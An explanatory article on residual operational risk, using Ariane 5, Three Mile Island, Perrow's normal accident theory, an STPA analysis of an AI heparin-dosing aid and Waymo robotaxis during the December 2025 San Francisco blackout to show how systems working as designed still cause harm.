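# Residual operational risk: why well-designed systems remain dangerous in high-stakes use

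## What is residual risk, and what makes a setting high-stakes?

Residual risk is the risk that remains in a product or system after its makers and users have taken all the protective measures they are going to take. The term comes from safety engineering, which aims to keep machines, vehicles and industrial plants from injuring people. Every product carries some residual risk, though it can be very small. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) puts the fatality risk for commercial jets in 2022 at 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who flew every day would fly for about 25,000 years on average before a fatal accident.

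Residual operational risk is the part of residual risk that arises in use. Much of it depends on things the designer does not control, such as how many people rely on the product, who checks its output and how fast a mistake turns into an injury. The same machine can be almost harmless in one workplace and injure someone every other week in another, and tests of the machine alone will not reveal this difference.

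### Harm, hazard and risk

Harm means injury, death or serious damage to people, property or the environment. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under certain surrounding conditions. For example, if a device that calculates drug doses on a hospital ward displays a dose ten times too high, that is a hazard. It leads to harm only if a nurse accepts the figure and the drug is one that injures a patient at ten times the correct dose.

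Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who write safety standards, breaks likelihood into people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of an event that can cause harm, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. This breakdown is useful because different people control different parts. The manufacturer of the dose calculator has most influence over how often a wrong dose appears, while the hospital decides how many patients depend on the device and whether anybody checks it.

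Sources define "hazard" differently. ISO/IEC define it as any "potential source of harm", which would include a bottle of acid even in a locked cupboard, while many system engineers use the word only for a dangerous state of the whole system. Britain's Office for Product Safety and Standards wrote its own glossary, the *Risk Lexicon*, because so many definitions were in circulation.

### Why reliability is not safety

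A part or system fails when it stops doing what its specification requires. Its reliability is the probability that it meets its specification for a given time under stated conditions. Both terms therefore depend on what somebody wrote down or assumed. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives the example of a driver who brakes too late to avoid the car in front. People would not say that the brakes failed, because they were not designed to stop a car in so short a distance.

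Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, and it depends on both the system and its surroundings, so a reliable device can be unsafe. In a column for Communications of the ACM, Leveson compares firing a gun in an empty desert with firing it in a crowded shopping mall. The gun is equally reliable in both places, but firing it in the mall may kill people.

An unreliable device can also be safe. Imagine a lift whose brakes clamp the rails whenever the power flickers. It strands its passengers every week and never drops them. Engineers call such a design fail-safe, meaning that when it fails, it fails into a state that is not dangerous. (Even this depends on the surroundings. A stranded passenger who is having a heart attack would not call the lift safe.)

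Making something more reliable sometimes makes it less safe. Leveson gives the example of a pressure tank, which ruptures less often if engineers strengthen it but may do more damage when it does, because it ruptures at a higher pressure.

The distinction matters for AI because developers often treat a system that does what they intended as a safe one. Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that this confuses requirements engineering, which specifies what a system should do, with safety work, which starts from the harm the system could do whether or not it meets those requirements. For example, if the dose calculator's specification requires rounding to the nearest milligram, and that is too coarse for a newborn, the device can injure a child even when it works as specified.

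### The order of protective measures

Inherent risk is what engineers call the risk that exists before anyone takes precautions, and residual risk is what remains afterwards. In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, a former refinery risk assessor describes how mature industries report the two side by side. The difference between them is the company's estimate of how much its precautions have reduced the risk.

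Those precautions come in a standard order of priority, which ISO/IEC set out as follows:

1. Remove the hazard, or reduce the risk, by changing the design.
2. Add guards and protective devices against what the design could not remove.
3. Inform the user about what is left, through instructions and warnings and, where necessary, training.

For the dose calculator, a design measure would be software that cannot display a dose above the drug's known maximum. A safeguard would be an alarm, or a lock that opens only when a pharmacist confirms an unusual dose. Training would teach nurses to compare the dose with the patient's weight before acting on it.

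Design comes first in this order because a design change is likely to keep working whatever the user does. Guards break, or people in a hurry find ways round them, and people do not always read or follow instructions. ISO/IEC therefore forbid designers to use information as a substitute for better design or proper guards. For high-risk AI systems, *Article 9* of the EU AI Act sets the same order: design, then control measures, then information and training. It also requires the residual risk to be acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system overall.

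The lawmakers evidently did not expect the residual risk to be zero. With all three kinds of measure in place on the imaginary ward, the calculator can still show a wrong dose that is below the maximum. A nurse may have muted the alarm after a week of false alerts, and the training may not help much at four in the morning.

Some risk also remains because the same property makes a system both useful and dangerous. A scalpel sharp enough for surgery can also injure someone. Leveson gives the example of nuclear weapons, where the most effective protections against accidental detonation, short of not building the weapon, also make it less likely to detonate when intended.

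Safeguards can also be broken without anyone knowing. The MIRI essay compares a flat tyre, which the driver notices at once, with a flat spare, which the driver discovers only when it is needed. A refinery's emergency valve may likewise be stuck for months while everything appears normal. Safeguards can even start an accident. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, cite the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, causing part of the core to melt.

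Risk also remains from hazards that nobody identified. ISO/IEC point out that "safe" can only mean protected from recognised hazards, and no measure in the list addresses a hazard missing from the analysis. Finally, companies stop reducing risk when someone judges the remainder tolerable, because further reduction costs money and makes the system less functional. Who makes that judgement, and what number they use, is disputed.

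### Operating context and operational design domain

Every safety analysis assumes some conditions of use. Engineers of automated vehicles state the conditions in which a system is designed to work, which they call its operational design domain. A self-driving car's domain might be motorways in clear weather. As Khlaaf notes, evidence that the car is safe there does not show that it is safe on city streets or in a storm.

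The operating context consists of the people, procedures, infrastructure and environment a system encounters in actual use, and the scale of that use. It can depart from the documented design domain without anyone deciding that it should. A hospital may buy a dose calculator for adult wards and, two years later, lend it to the children's ward. It may cut the night shift from four nurses to three. Neither change alters the device, and the manufacturer may never hear of either. According to the National Academies, the usual method of assurance depends on the system running in environments similar to those its designers considered.

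General-purpose AI models are even harder to assess this way. Khlaaf argues that nobody can properly assess their risk because their developers do not state an operating domain, which leaves too many possible uses, each with its own ways of going wrong. She proposes assessing one application at a time and describing its users, data and interfaces, and the people its output affects. Aviation regulators similarly certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. The drawback is that an assessment of one use is little help in assessing another.

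### What makes a setting high-stakes

The same language model may give a wrong answer that spoils a dinner recipe or one that compromises a patient's treatment. Medical treatment is a high-stakes setting because it combines the potential for severe or irreversible harm with little time to intervene and disturbances that spread.

Severity and irreversibility are separate. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, use two similar axes, severity and persistence, to sort scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence is how hard the harm is to interrupt once it has started. A bank error that empties ten thousand accounts overnight is severe, but the bank can put the money back, whereas the loss of a leg affects one person and is permanent. The AI Act also considers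 reversibility. Under Article 7, which applies from December 2027 at the earliest, the Commission may add new uses to the Act's list of high-risk systems. One criterion, in the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, is how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome, and harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible.

People need time to act on a mistake before it does damage. An error in a monthly stock report can wait until somebody spots it, but the crew of an aircraft may have only a few seconds to respond to an error in the flight controls. Even an accurate warning is useless if it comes too late.

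Whether a disturbance spreads depends largely on how tightly a system's processes are coupled. Tight coupling leaves little time or slack to stop one disturbance from causing the next. Dulac and colleagues describe how trouble in a tightly coupled system grows before operators understand what is happening, even if they could otherwise have contained it. Designers can often loosen the coupling. For example, air traffic controllers keep aircraft well apart so that they have time to correct a mistake. There is always some pressure to reduce this kind of slack, because it looks like waste to anyone counting flights per hour.

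Whether a setting is high-stakes depends on what the system is used for as well as the sector it is used in. Stix and colleagues name critical national infrastructure, the military and AI research as examples, but they define a deployment context as a use case together with an environment. Software that plans the canteen menu in a nuclear power station is not a high-stakes system, though it might become one if someone connected it to the network that runs the cooling pumps.

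### One device in two places

An example with invented numbers shows how much context can matter. Suppose the dose calculator gives a wrong output in 1 of every 10,000 uses, and its specification allows this. Ward A is quiet and uses the device 1,000 times a year. The nurses have time to check and catch 90% of the errors, and since the drugs are mild, only 10% of the missed errors injure someone. Network B, a hospital chain, uses the same device a million times a year, mostly in emergency and intensive care. Its hurried staff catch half of the errors, and half of the missed ones injure a patient.

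The expected number of injuries per year is the number of uses per year multiplied by the error rate, the share of errors that staff miss, and the share of missed errors that cause an injury.

| | Ward A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per year | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrong outputs per year (1 in 10,000) | 0.1 | 100 |
| Share that staff miss | 10% | 50% |
| Missed errors per year | 0.01 | 50 |
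| Share of missed errors that injure | 10% | 50% |
| **Injuries per year** | **0.001** | **25** |

With the same device design, the expected injury rate is one in a thousand years in ward A and one every two weeks in network B. Of this 25,000-fold difference, a factor of 1,000 comes from the number of uses, and the remaining factor of 25 comes from differences in staff checking and patient vulnerability.

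If the staff's checking counts as the protective measure, the table also gives the inherent risk. Without any checking, ward A would have 0.01 injuries a year and network B would have 50. Both hospitals' procedures describe the checking in the same words, but it removes nine tenths of the risk in one place and half in the other.

Suppose that network B now wants to improve. If its staff caught 90% of errors, as ward A's do, injuries would fall from 25 a year to 5. To get the same result from the device alone, the manufacturer would have to make it five times as accurate, with one error in 50,000 uses. To bring network B down to ward A's yearly figure by accuracy alone would take one error in 250 million. (This arithmetic assumes that people go on checking just as carefully when the device is hardly ever wrong, which is doubtful.)

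Ward A's staff cannot learn much from the ward's own record. A ward of the same size with network B's habits and patients would average one injury in forty years, 25 times ward A's rate, and would still most likely have none in a decade. ISO/IEC caution that an absence of past incidents does not necessarily mean low risk, and this fully applies to a small ward.

The study of residual operational risk centers on three questions. Why does a well-designed system remain dangerous even when every part works as intended? How does use create hazards that the designers did not foresee, including hazards from relying on human supervisors? How do industries with decades of experience of such risk, especially aviation and nuclear power, manage it, and how well do their methods work?

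## How can an accident happen when every part works as designed?

Parts that all meet their specifications can still cause an accident through the way they interact. Engineers have traditionally tried to prevent accidents by choosing stronger parts, installing spares and replacing components before they wear out. This works when an accident begins with something breaking, but Leveson argues that many accidents do not. In *Engineering a Safer World* she concludes that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety".

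Leveson uses the loss of Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe that crashed in 1999, to show that reliability is not sufficient for safety. The probe's software had to switch off the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected through sensors on the landing legs. The legs most likely produced a brief signal when they unfolded during the descent. Such noise was normal, and nothing was wrong with the legs. But the programmers had instructions to treat a signal from the legs as a landing, so the software switched off the engines about 40 metres up. The *STPA Handbook*, a guide to Leveson's method of hazard analysis, suggests that the software was running at that moment only because the programmers had started it early to spread the processor's workload.

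A system can also be safe without being reliable, like the lift that stops whenever the power flickers. Leveson also describes operators who ignore a procedure because following it would be dangerous in their situation. They are unreliable by definition, but they have sometimes prevented accidents. Her claim that safety does not require reliability has limits, since an airliner over the Atlantic cannot simply stop and needs reliable engines to keep its passengers safe.

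### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5, an uncrewed European rocket, broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its launch sequence. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a navigation unit that engineers had reused from Ariane 4 with almost the same software. The unit calculated the rocket's speed and orientation from gyroscope and accelerometer readings.

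Part of the software aligned these sensors before launch. One of the numbers it calculated, the horizontal bias, depended on the rocket's horizontal speed. The software converted this number from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. About 37 seconds after the main engine ignited, the number grew too large and the conversion produced an error. The unit then reported the error, stored the details and shut down, as its specification required after any such error.

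A backup unit running in parallel had shut down a twentieth of a second earlier for the same reason. The active unit then sent a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned sharply, the air tore its boosters loose, and the self-destruct system destroyed it, as designed.

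The engineers had found seven variables that might cause an overflow. They protected only four, because they wanted to keep the processor below 80% of its capacity. They left the other three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, because they reasoned that these were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. This was true of the horizontal bias on Ariane 4, which could not gain enough horizontal speed in its first 40 seconds of flight to exceed the limit, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast.

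The alignment software had no use after lift-off on either rocket. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that, if a countdown stopped late, the launch team could restart it without waiting 45 minutes for a new alignment. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they did not want to change software that worked.

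The backup did not help because it was designed for random breakdowns. If each unit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down at random during a flight, and the breakdowns are independent, both will break down on one flight in a million. But these two units ran identical software on nearly identical data, so an input that stopped one was almost certain to stop the other. When several parts or safeguards fail for one shared reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

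A ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have revealed the problem, according to the Board. Nobody ran one, because the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification. Later simulations of the whole flight used a software substitute for the unit, partly because the test equipment could not reproduce its precision. The planners assumed that the real unit had already been validated by its own tests and its use on Ariane 4. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reports that Boeing made a similar argument, based on earlier use, for a subsystem of the 737 MAX.

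Ariane 5 supports Leveson's claim, although the unprotected conversion could be called just a bug, and the Board blames "specification and design errors in the software". The Board also notes that the supplier had followed its specification, and it describes the two units that shut down as healthy. Better-made units running the same software would have shut down at the same moment.

### Three Mile Island

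The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 involved small part failures, but much of the damage came from equipment and people doing what their designers and trainers had intended. The reactor heated water in a closed circuit, under enough pressure to keep the water from boiling. This water passed its heat to a second circuit, where steam drove the turbine.

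1. At about 4 a.m. the pumps that supplied the second circuit stopped. The turbine shut down and backup pumps started, both as designed. But the backup water could not get through, because two valves had stayed closed after maintenance. The operators discovered this eight minutes later.
2. Pressure rose in the reactor's circuit, since too little water was carrying the heat away. A relief valve opened, and within seconds the reactor shut itself down. The core still needed cooling, because nuclear fuel goes on producing heat after shutdown.
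3. The pressure fell and the control system commanded the relief valve to close. It stuck open. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators concluded that the valve had closed. In fact the light showed only the command sent to the valve, and no indicator showed the valve's position.
4. Water escaped through the open valve. Emergency pumps automatically forced more water in, but a gauge suggested that the circuit was becoming too full. The gauge measured the level in a tank connected to the circuit, where steam forming elsewhere was pushing the water up. The operators' training had warned them not to let this tank fill completely, so they cut back the emergency flow.
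5. The main pumps began to shake because they were pumping a mixture of water and steam. The operators switched them off to avoid damaging them, and the top of the core boiled dry.
6. After about two hours and twenty minutes, the operators closed another valve in the same pipe, which stopped the leak. It was too late to save the core, about half of which melted.

The accident killed nobody, and the building around the reactor held back most of the radioactive material.

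The indicator light at Three Mile Island worked as its designers intended, but it misled the operators because it did not show what they needed to know. Temperature sensors in the pipe beyond the relief valve did show unusually high readings, but the valve had been leaking for some time and the operators had become used to high readings. *Engineering a Safer World* lists the accident among those that happened because operators followed their training.

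### Perrow's normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of normal accidents in response to the Three Mile Island accident and published it in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people design and run them. By "normal" he meant that such accidents follow from the nature of the system, not that they are frequent.

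Interactive complexity and tight coupling make a system prone to such accidents. Dulac and colleagues describe interactive complexity as the potential for unplanned interactions that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand. At Three Mile Island, for example, a leak made a tank look too full. Tight coupling is a lack of slack between processes. Complexity keeps operators from understanding a problem, and tight coupling makes the problem worse while they try.

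Perrow used the two properties to classify industries. He called interactions "linear" when they follow an expected sequence that operators can easily see, as on an assembly line.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, power grids, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most other manufacturing, post offices | Universities, research firms, mines |

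Perrow expected normal accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, which are in the upper right of the table. A university is complex, and its committees may interact in ways that nobody planned, but it is loosely coupled, so there is usually time to fix a mistake in the timetable. A dam is tightly coupled because it can release its water very quickly, but engineers understand how one event leads to the next. Perrow placed the industries in the table by judgement, without a measured scale.

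Perrow also thought that no organisation could do a good job of managing a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity requires people on the spot to be free to investigate and improvise, but tight coupling leaves no time for discussion, so everyone must carry out rehearsed responses immediately, and a control room cannot fully do both. The operators at Three Mile Island followed their training in a situation it had not covered. Perrow concluded that society should abandon nuclear power because its worst accidents would be catastrophic and good management could not rule them out.

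Perrow thought that adding safeguards could increase the risk. Each one adds parts that can interact with the rest of the system, as the piece of zirconium did in the Fermi reactor. People may also check less carefully when they know a backup exists, and managers may use the extra protection to run the plant faster, which uses up the added safety margin.

Dulac and colleagues accept much of this argument but reject the conclusion. They point out that Perrow considers only redundancy, meaning backups and duplicate protections. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary connections, or shape plugs so that nobody can connect the wrong cables. These changes often make a system simpler. Engineers also don't need to foresee every accident to limit the damage. For example, a ship can carry lifeboats even if nobody has listed all the ways it could sink.

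This is a good reply to the claim that accidents are inevitable, but it does not apply equally everywhere, because some coupling comes from physics. The fuel in any large reactor produces heat after shutdown. A designer can give the operators hours to respond instead of minutes, but someone or something must eventually remove that heat.

### Accidents as problems of control

Perrow's theory identifies dangerous kinds of system, but it gives little help to engineers who have to build them. Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), is more practical. It treats safety as keeping a system's behaviour within limits, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. Component failure is one of several ways a system can break those limits.

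The basic unit of the model is a control loop. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, acts on a process and receives feedback about the result. It chooses its actions using a process model, which is its picture of the process's current state. For a person this is a mental model, while for a thermostat it may be a single stored temperature. Real systems have many loops, arranged in layers. For instance, an autopilot moves the surfaces on the wings and tail that steer an aircraft, the pilots control the autopilot, and air traffic controllers direct the pilots.

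*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) lists four things a controller needs: a goal that includes the safety limits, the ability to affect the process, the ability to observe its state, and a model of how it behaves. The operators at Three Mile Island wanted to keep the core cool and had working pumps to do it, but they could not observe the valve, so their model of the plant was wrong and their actions made matters worse.

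The Ariane 5 failure fits the same description. The main computer read a diagnostic pattern as data about the rocket's orientation, and its commands would have been reasonable if the rocket had really been pointing the wrong way. In both cases, engineers looking only for broken parts might find nothing to repair, whereas engineers using the model would examine the link between process and controller.

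STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) uses this model to look for accidents before they happen. The engineer John Thomas describes four steps in the *STPA Handbook*:

1. Decide which losses to prevent, which states of the system could lead to them, and which limits would keep the system out of those states.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what controls each process and what feedback comes back.
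3. Go through every control action and ask how it could be unsafe.
4. Work out why each unsafe action might occur, or why a safe one might have no effect, and change the design accordingly.

For the third step, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) lists four ways a controller can act unsafely: it may give an unsafe command, fail to give one that safety requires, give a command too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. The list is useful because people looking for errors tend to consider wrong commands and forget the other three.

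### A worked example: a recommended dose

Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to recommend infusion rates for heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Too much heparin can cause severe bleeding, and too little can allow a clot to form. The model bases its recommendation on the patient's blood tests. A nurse confirms the rate, and a pump delivers the drug.

**Step 1 is to define the losses, hazards and limits.** The loss to prevent is a patient's injury or death. The two main hazards are that a patient receives more heparin than is safe or less than the patient needs. The system under analysis now includes the nurse, the pump and the patient, so a wrong number on the screen is a cause of these hazards rather than a hazard in itself. The first limit, which rules out both hazards, is that the rate must stay within the range that is safe for the patient's present condition. The second is that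 if this fails, staff must detect an overdose in time to treat it.

The second step is to draw the control structure. The nurse controls the pump, which controls the flow of the drug. The laboratory sends test results to the patient's electronic record. The model reads them there and recommends a rate to the nurse. The nurse sees the recommended rate and the patient, but suppose the screen does not show which blood test the model used. Drawing the structure alone shows that the nurse has to approve a recommendation without the information needed to judge it.

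**Step 3: unsafe actions.** Each row below takes one of the four possibilities and applies it to the model and to the nurse.

| How the action is unsafe | The model | The nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Given wrongly | Recommends a higher rate for a patient who is bleeding | Confirms a rate meant for another patient |
| Not given | Recommends no reduction although the blood is clotting too slowly | Does not confirm a reduction that the patient needs |
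| Given at the wrong time | Recommends an increase before the last one has taken effect | Confirms an increase three hours late |
| Stopped too soon or kept up too long | Continues to recommend the infusion right up to an operation | Ends the infusion while the patient still needs it |

For example, a nurse may confirm a recommended increase in a drug's infusion rate three hours late. The model bases its recommendation on a six o'clock blood test, and the recommendation is correct for that test. An emergency elsewhere on the ward then keeps the nurse away until nine. By then the patient's blood is clotting more slowly, and the higher rate has become dangerous. The nurse checks the name, drug and rate on the screen, as the procedure requires, and the pump delivers exactly that rate.

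The patient may bleed even though no part has failed. Testing the model's accuracy against past blood tests would not reveal this problem, because the model's answer was correct. A more accurate pump would not help either.

The analysis suggests that the screen should show the time of the blood test and that a recommendation should expire after, say, an hour. But if the model recommends a reduction and the nurse is late, the recommendation may disappear while the pump continues at the old, excessive rate. The designers therefore have to return to the second row of the table and add an alarm for reductions that nobody has confirmed. In STPA, designers often have to check the list again after each change to the design.

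The method prompts people to look in many places, but they still have to recognise what they find, and a team with no nurse might never think of the emergency elsewhere on the ward. It also does not estimate how often each scenario will occur. The Handbook links every scenario to a loss so that analysts can rank scenarios by what is at stake. But a hospital with forty scenarios that all end in serious injury, and money to address only five, would still want to know which are likely.

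### Does an accident prove that the design was bad?

One might object that "well-designed" is an empty term here, because any accident shows that the design was defective. On this view, a rocket that breaks up because of its software was badly designed, and so was a control panel that misleads its operators.

We should judge a design by what a competent team could have known before the accident. In the early nineteenth century, high-pressure steam engines often exploded. *Engineering a Safer World* explains that engineers knew a great deal about how steam drove an engine but little about how pressure built up in a boiler or how corrosion weakened it. An explosion then did not prove that the engineer had done poor work by the standards of the time, though building the same boiler a century later would have been inexcusable.

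Ariane 5 does worse by this standard. Its builders knew its trajectory and could have run the missing test. But leaving the same conversion unprotected was defensible on Ariane 4. So both the quality of the software's design and its safety depend on which rocket it was in.

The designers and operators of Three Mile Island could also have known more. In September 1977, a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant of similar design in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote a memo asking that operators be given clearer instructions, but none reached Three Mile Island before the accident.

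Kroll and colleagues argue that major disasters that look like freak events usually turn out, on closer study, to involve hazards that people knew about but did not act on, for organisational, political or economic reasons. If they are right, much of the risk that remains in well-regarded systems is known to people who cannot change the design.

Hindsight can, however, make a warning seem more obvious than it was. Dulac and colleagues report that the Space Shuttle had over 3,000 waivers at any time, each allowing it to fly with a potential problem that had not been completely resolved. With so many open problems, investigators of almost any accident would find an earlier warning, but managers could not necessarily have picked it out from the thousands of others. To judge those managers fairly, investigators should consider how the problem looked among all the others before the accident.

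### Can anyone test Perrow's theory?

Critics have also questioned whether any evidence could count against Perrow's theory. An accident at a nuclear plant would match the theory's prediction, but forty years without one would not refute it. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that a record without normal accidents cannot rule out a later one.

In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins adds that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents, that its poorly defined concepts leave its scope unclear, and that parts of it appear to be wrong. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2015) also criticize key concepts as ambiguous.

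Perrow reserved the term "normal accident" for accidents that happen despite serious efforts to prevent them, through failures that interact unexpectedly. He did not count the chemical release at Bhopal in 1984 or the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986, because in his view the organisations had not tried hard enough to be safe. This restriction makes the theory more precise but also harder to test, because investigators nearly always find something that an organisation could have done better.

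To explain why more major accidents had not occurred, Perrow argued in 1984 that large nuclear plants had not been running long enough to reveal what could go wrong. He later added that a catastrophe requires an unlucky combination of circumstances, so most accidents do not become one. Both points are reasonable and explain why a decade without a major accident does not refute him, but they give no way to tell how many such decades would.

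The theory becomes testable if it makes a comparative prediction, for example that complex and tightly coupled systems have a higher rate of serious accidents per year of operation than simpler or more loosely coupled systems with similar hazards. Researchers would have to classify the systems before looking at their accident records, because otherwise they could label any safe system simple or loosely coupled to fit the theory.

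Researchers who study high-reliability organisations present air traffic control as a complex, tightly coupled system with very few accidents, which would count against Perrow's theory. Dulac and colleagues reply that it is loosely coupled, because controllers divide the airspace into separate sectors and keep aircraft far apart. Their argument at least rests on design features that anyone could have seen in advance. But as long as experts disagree about whether air traffic control is tightly coupled, its good record cannot settle whether Perrow was right.

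## How do operating conditions create hazards for robotaxis?

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, is the leading operator in the United States. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, with fewer serious crashes than human drivers. But a crash rate averages over all of a fleet's miles, most of which are in ordinary traffic. Waymo's worst days in 2025 and 2026 came when traffic lights were out, the street was under water or a road crew had closed the lane.

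### Four ways conditions create hazards

A robotaxi may meet conditions outside its operational design domain. The domain may include rain but not a street flooded to the door handles, and rain can flood a street that deeply in ten minutes. As a service expands, its cars meet more of these cases. The Star reported in *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) that Waymo's cars, by then in 15 American cities, kept meeting situations they were not prepared for.

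Robotaxis also depend on infrastructure that other organisations run, such as traffic lights, mobile networks and official weather warnings. Human drivers depend on much of it too, but when the lights fail they can wave each other through a junction.

Another hazard arises when many robotaxis need help at the same time. When a robotaxi's software is uncertain, it can request remote assistance, which is advice from a person elsewhere while the car still drives itself. A blackout affects every car in the district at once, much as one unexpected number stopped both navigation units on Ariane 5, and all the cars then need help from the same few people.

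Finally, the harm may fall on people who are not users. A stopped robotaxi delays its passenger, but it may also block an ambulance carrying a patient who never chose to use the service. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

### The San Francisco blackout

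On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Smart Cities Dive, the utility said the main outage began at 1:09 p.m., and about 130,000 customers had no power when it peaked two hours later. Many traffic lights went dark. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi passenger services, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

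Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn. The software can do this on its own, but it sometimes asks a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go, and the car stays stopped until the answer comes. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days after the blackout, that it had introduced these checks early in its deployment "out of an abundance of caution". They had worked in smaller outages, but on the day of the blackout Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals.

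For several hours Waymo saw no notable problem. At about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation rose far above their usual number, and agents took longer to answer. Some cars stood at dark junctions and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its ride service and began to park its cars or call them back to their depots.

The city's emergency services had met the problem earlier. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the police, fire and emergency departments, describes three incidents:

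- At 2:20 p.m. firefighters reached the burning substation and found a Waymo car blocking traffic. They had to move it to make room for other fire crews.
- At 5:14 p.m. dispatchers sent out an ambulance, which met a disabled Waymo car on the way. Staff called Waymo's hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- At 5:32 p.m. dispatchers sent firefighters to a fire in Chinatown and a message to robotaxi companies to avoid the area. The first crew arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo car blocked another. At 5:53 a dispatcher was still on hold with the company.

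In the Chinatown case, Mayor Daniel Lurie himself texted Waymo's co-chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that a car was keeping a fire truck from an active fire, according to Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026), a reprint from the San Francisco Chronicle. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times that day, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The hotline had also failed in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response.

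SFMTA counted 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transit vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. The agency expects that its count is too low, because staff had more urgent things to do than write reports. It also admits that it cannot easily separate the effects of the robotaxis from those of the blackout. Calls to the emergency number rose by about 40%, while reports about automated vehicles rose sevenfold, so the general rise in calls during an emergency explains little of the increase. SFMTA did not report what happened to the ambulance patient, so it is unclear whether the ambulance's delay caused harm or was a near miss.

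Most of the city's reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service. Cancelling new trips did not clear the streets, because cars already on the road still had to get through dark junctions or wait for someone to retrieve them.

Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car needed outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). SFCTA also reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it appears to have counted stops as cars, since only 829 cars were in the area. Waymo points out that some of the stops were unrelated to dark traffic signals, and that some of the retrieved cars were parked out of the way.

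These figures don't include how long each car was stopped or where. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic or how many cars the company had for each remote operator.

### How a queue can stop a fleet

The number of cars per remote operator matters because a fleet can stop without any car failing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 800 robotaxis are on the road and each sends the operators a request once every 100 minutes of driving. The operators receive 8 requests a minute and can answer 40, so a car rarely waits.

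Then the lights go out, and each car sends a request once per 10 minutes of driving. The 800 cars now send 80 requests a minute, twice as many as the agents can answer, and a backlog forms. Cars stopped in the queue send no new requests, so the backlog stops growing when 400 cars are stopped and the 400 still driving send 40 requests a minute. The agents release 40 cars a minute, so each car waits 10 minutes for its answer.

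More generally, let N be the number of cars, c the number of requests that the agents can answer per minute, and T the minutes each car drives between requests. If N is greater than c × T, then c × T cars are driving, N − c × T are standing, and each one waits N/c − T minutes. With 800 cars and 40 answers a minute, the results are:

| Driving time between requests | Cars driving | Cars standing | Wait for an answer |
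|---|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | Almost all | Almost none | Almost none |
| 15 minutes | 600 | 200 | 5 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 400 | 400 | 10 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 200 | 600 | 15 minutes |

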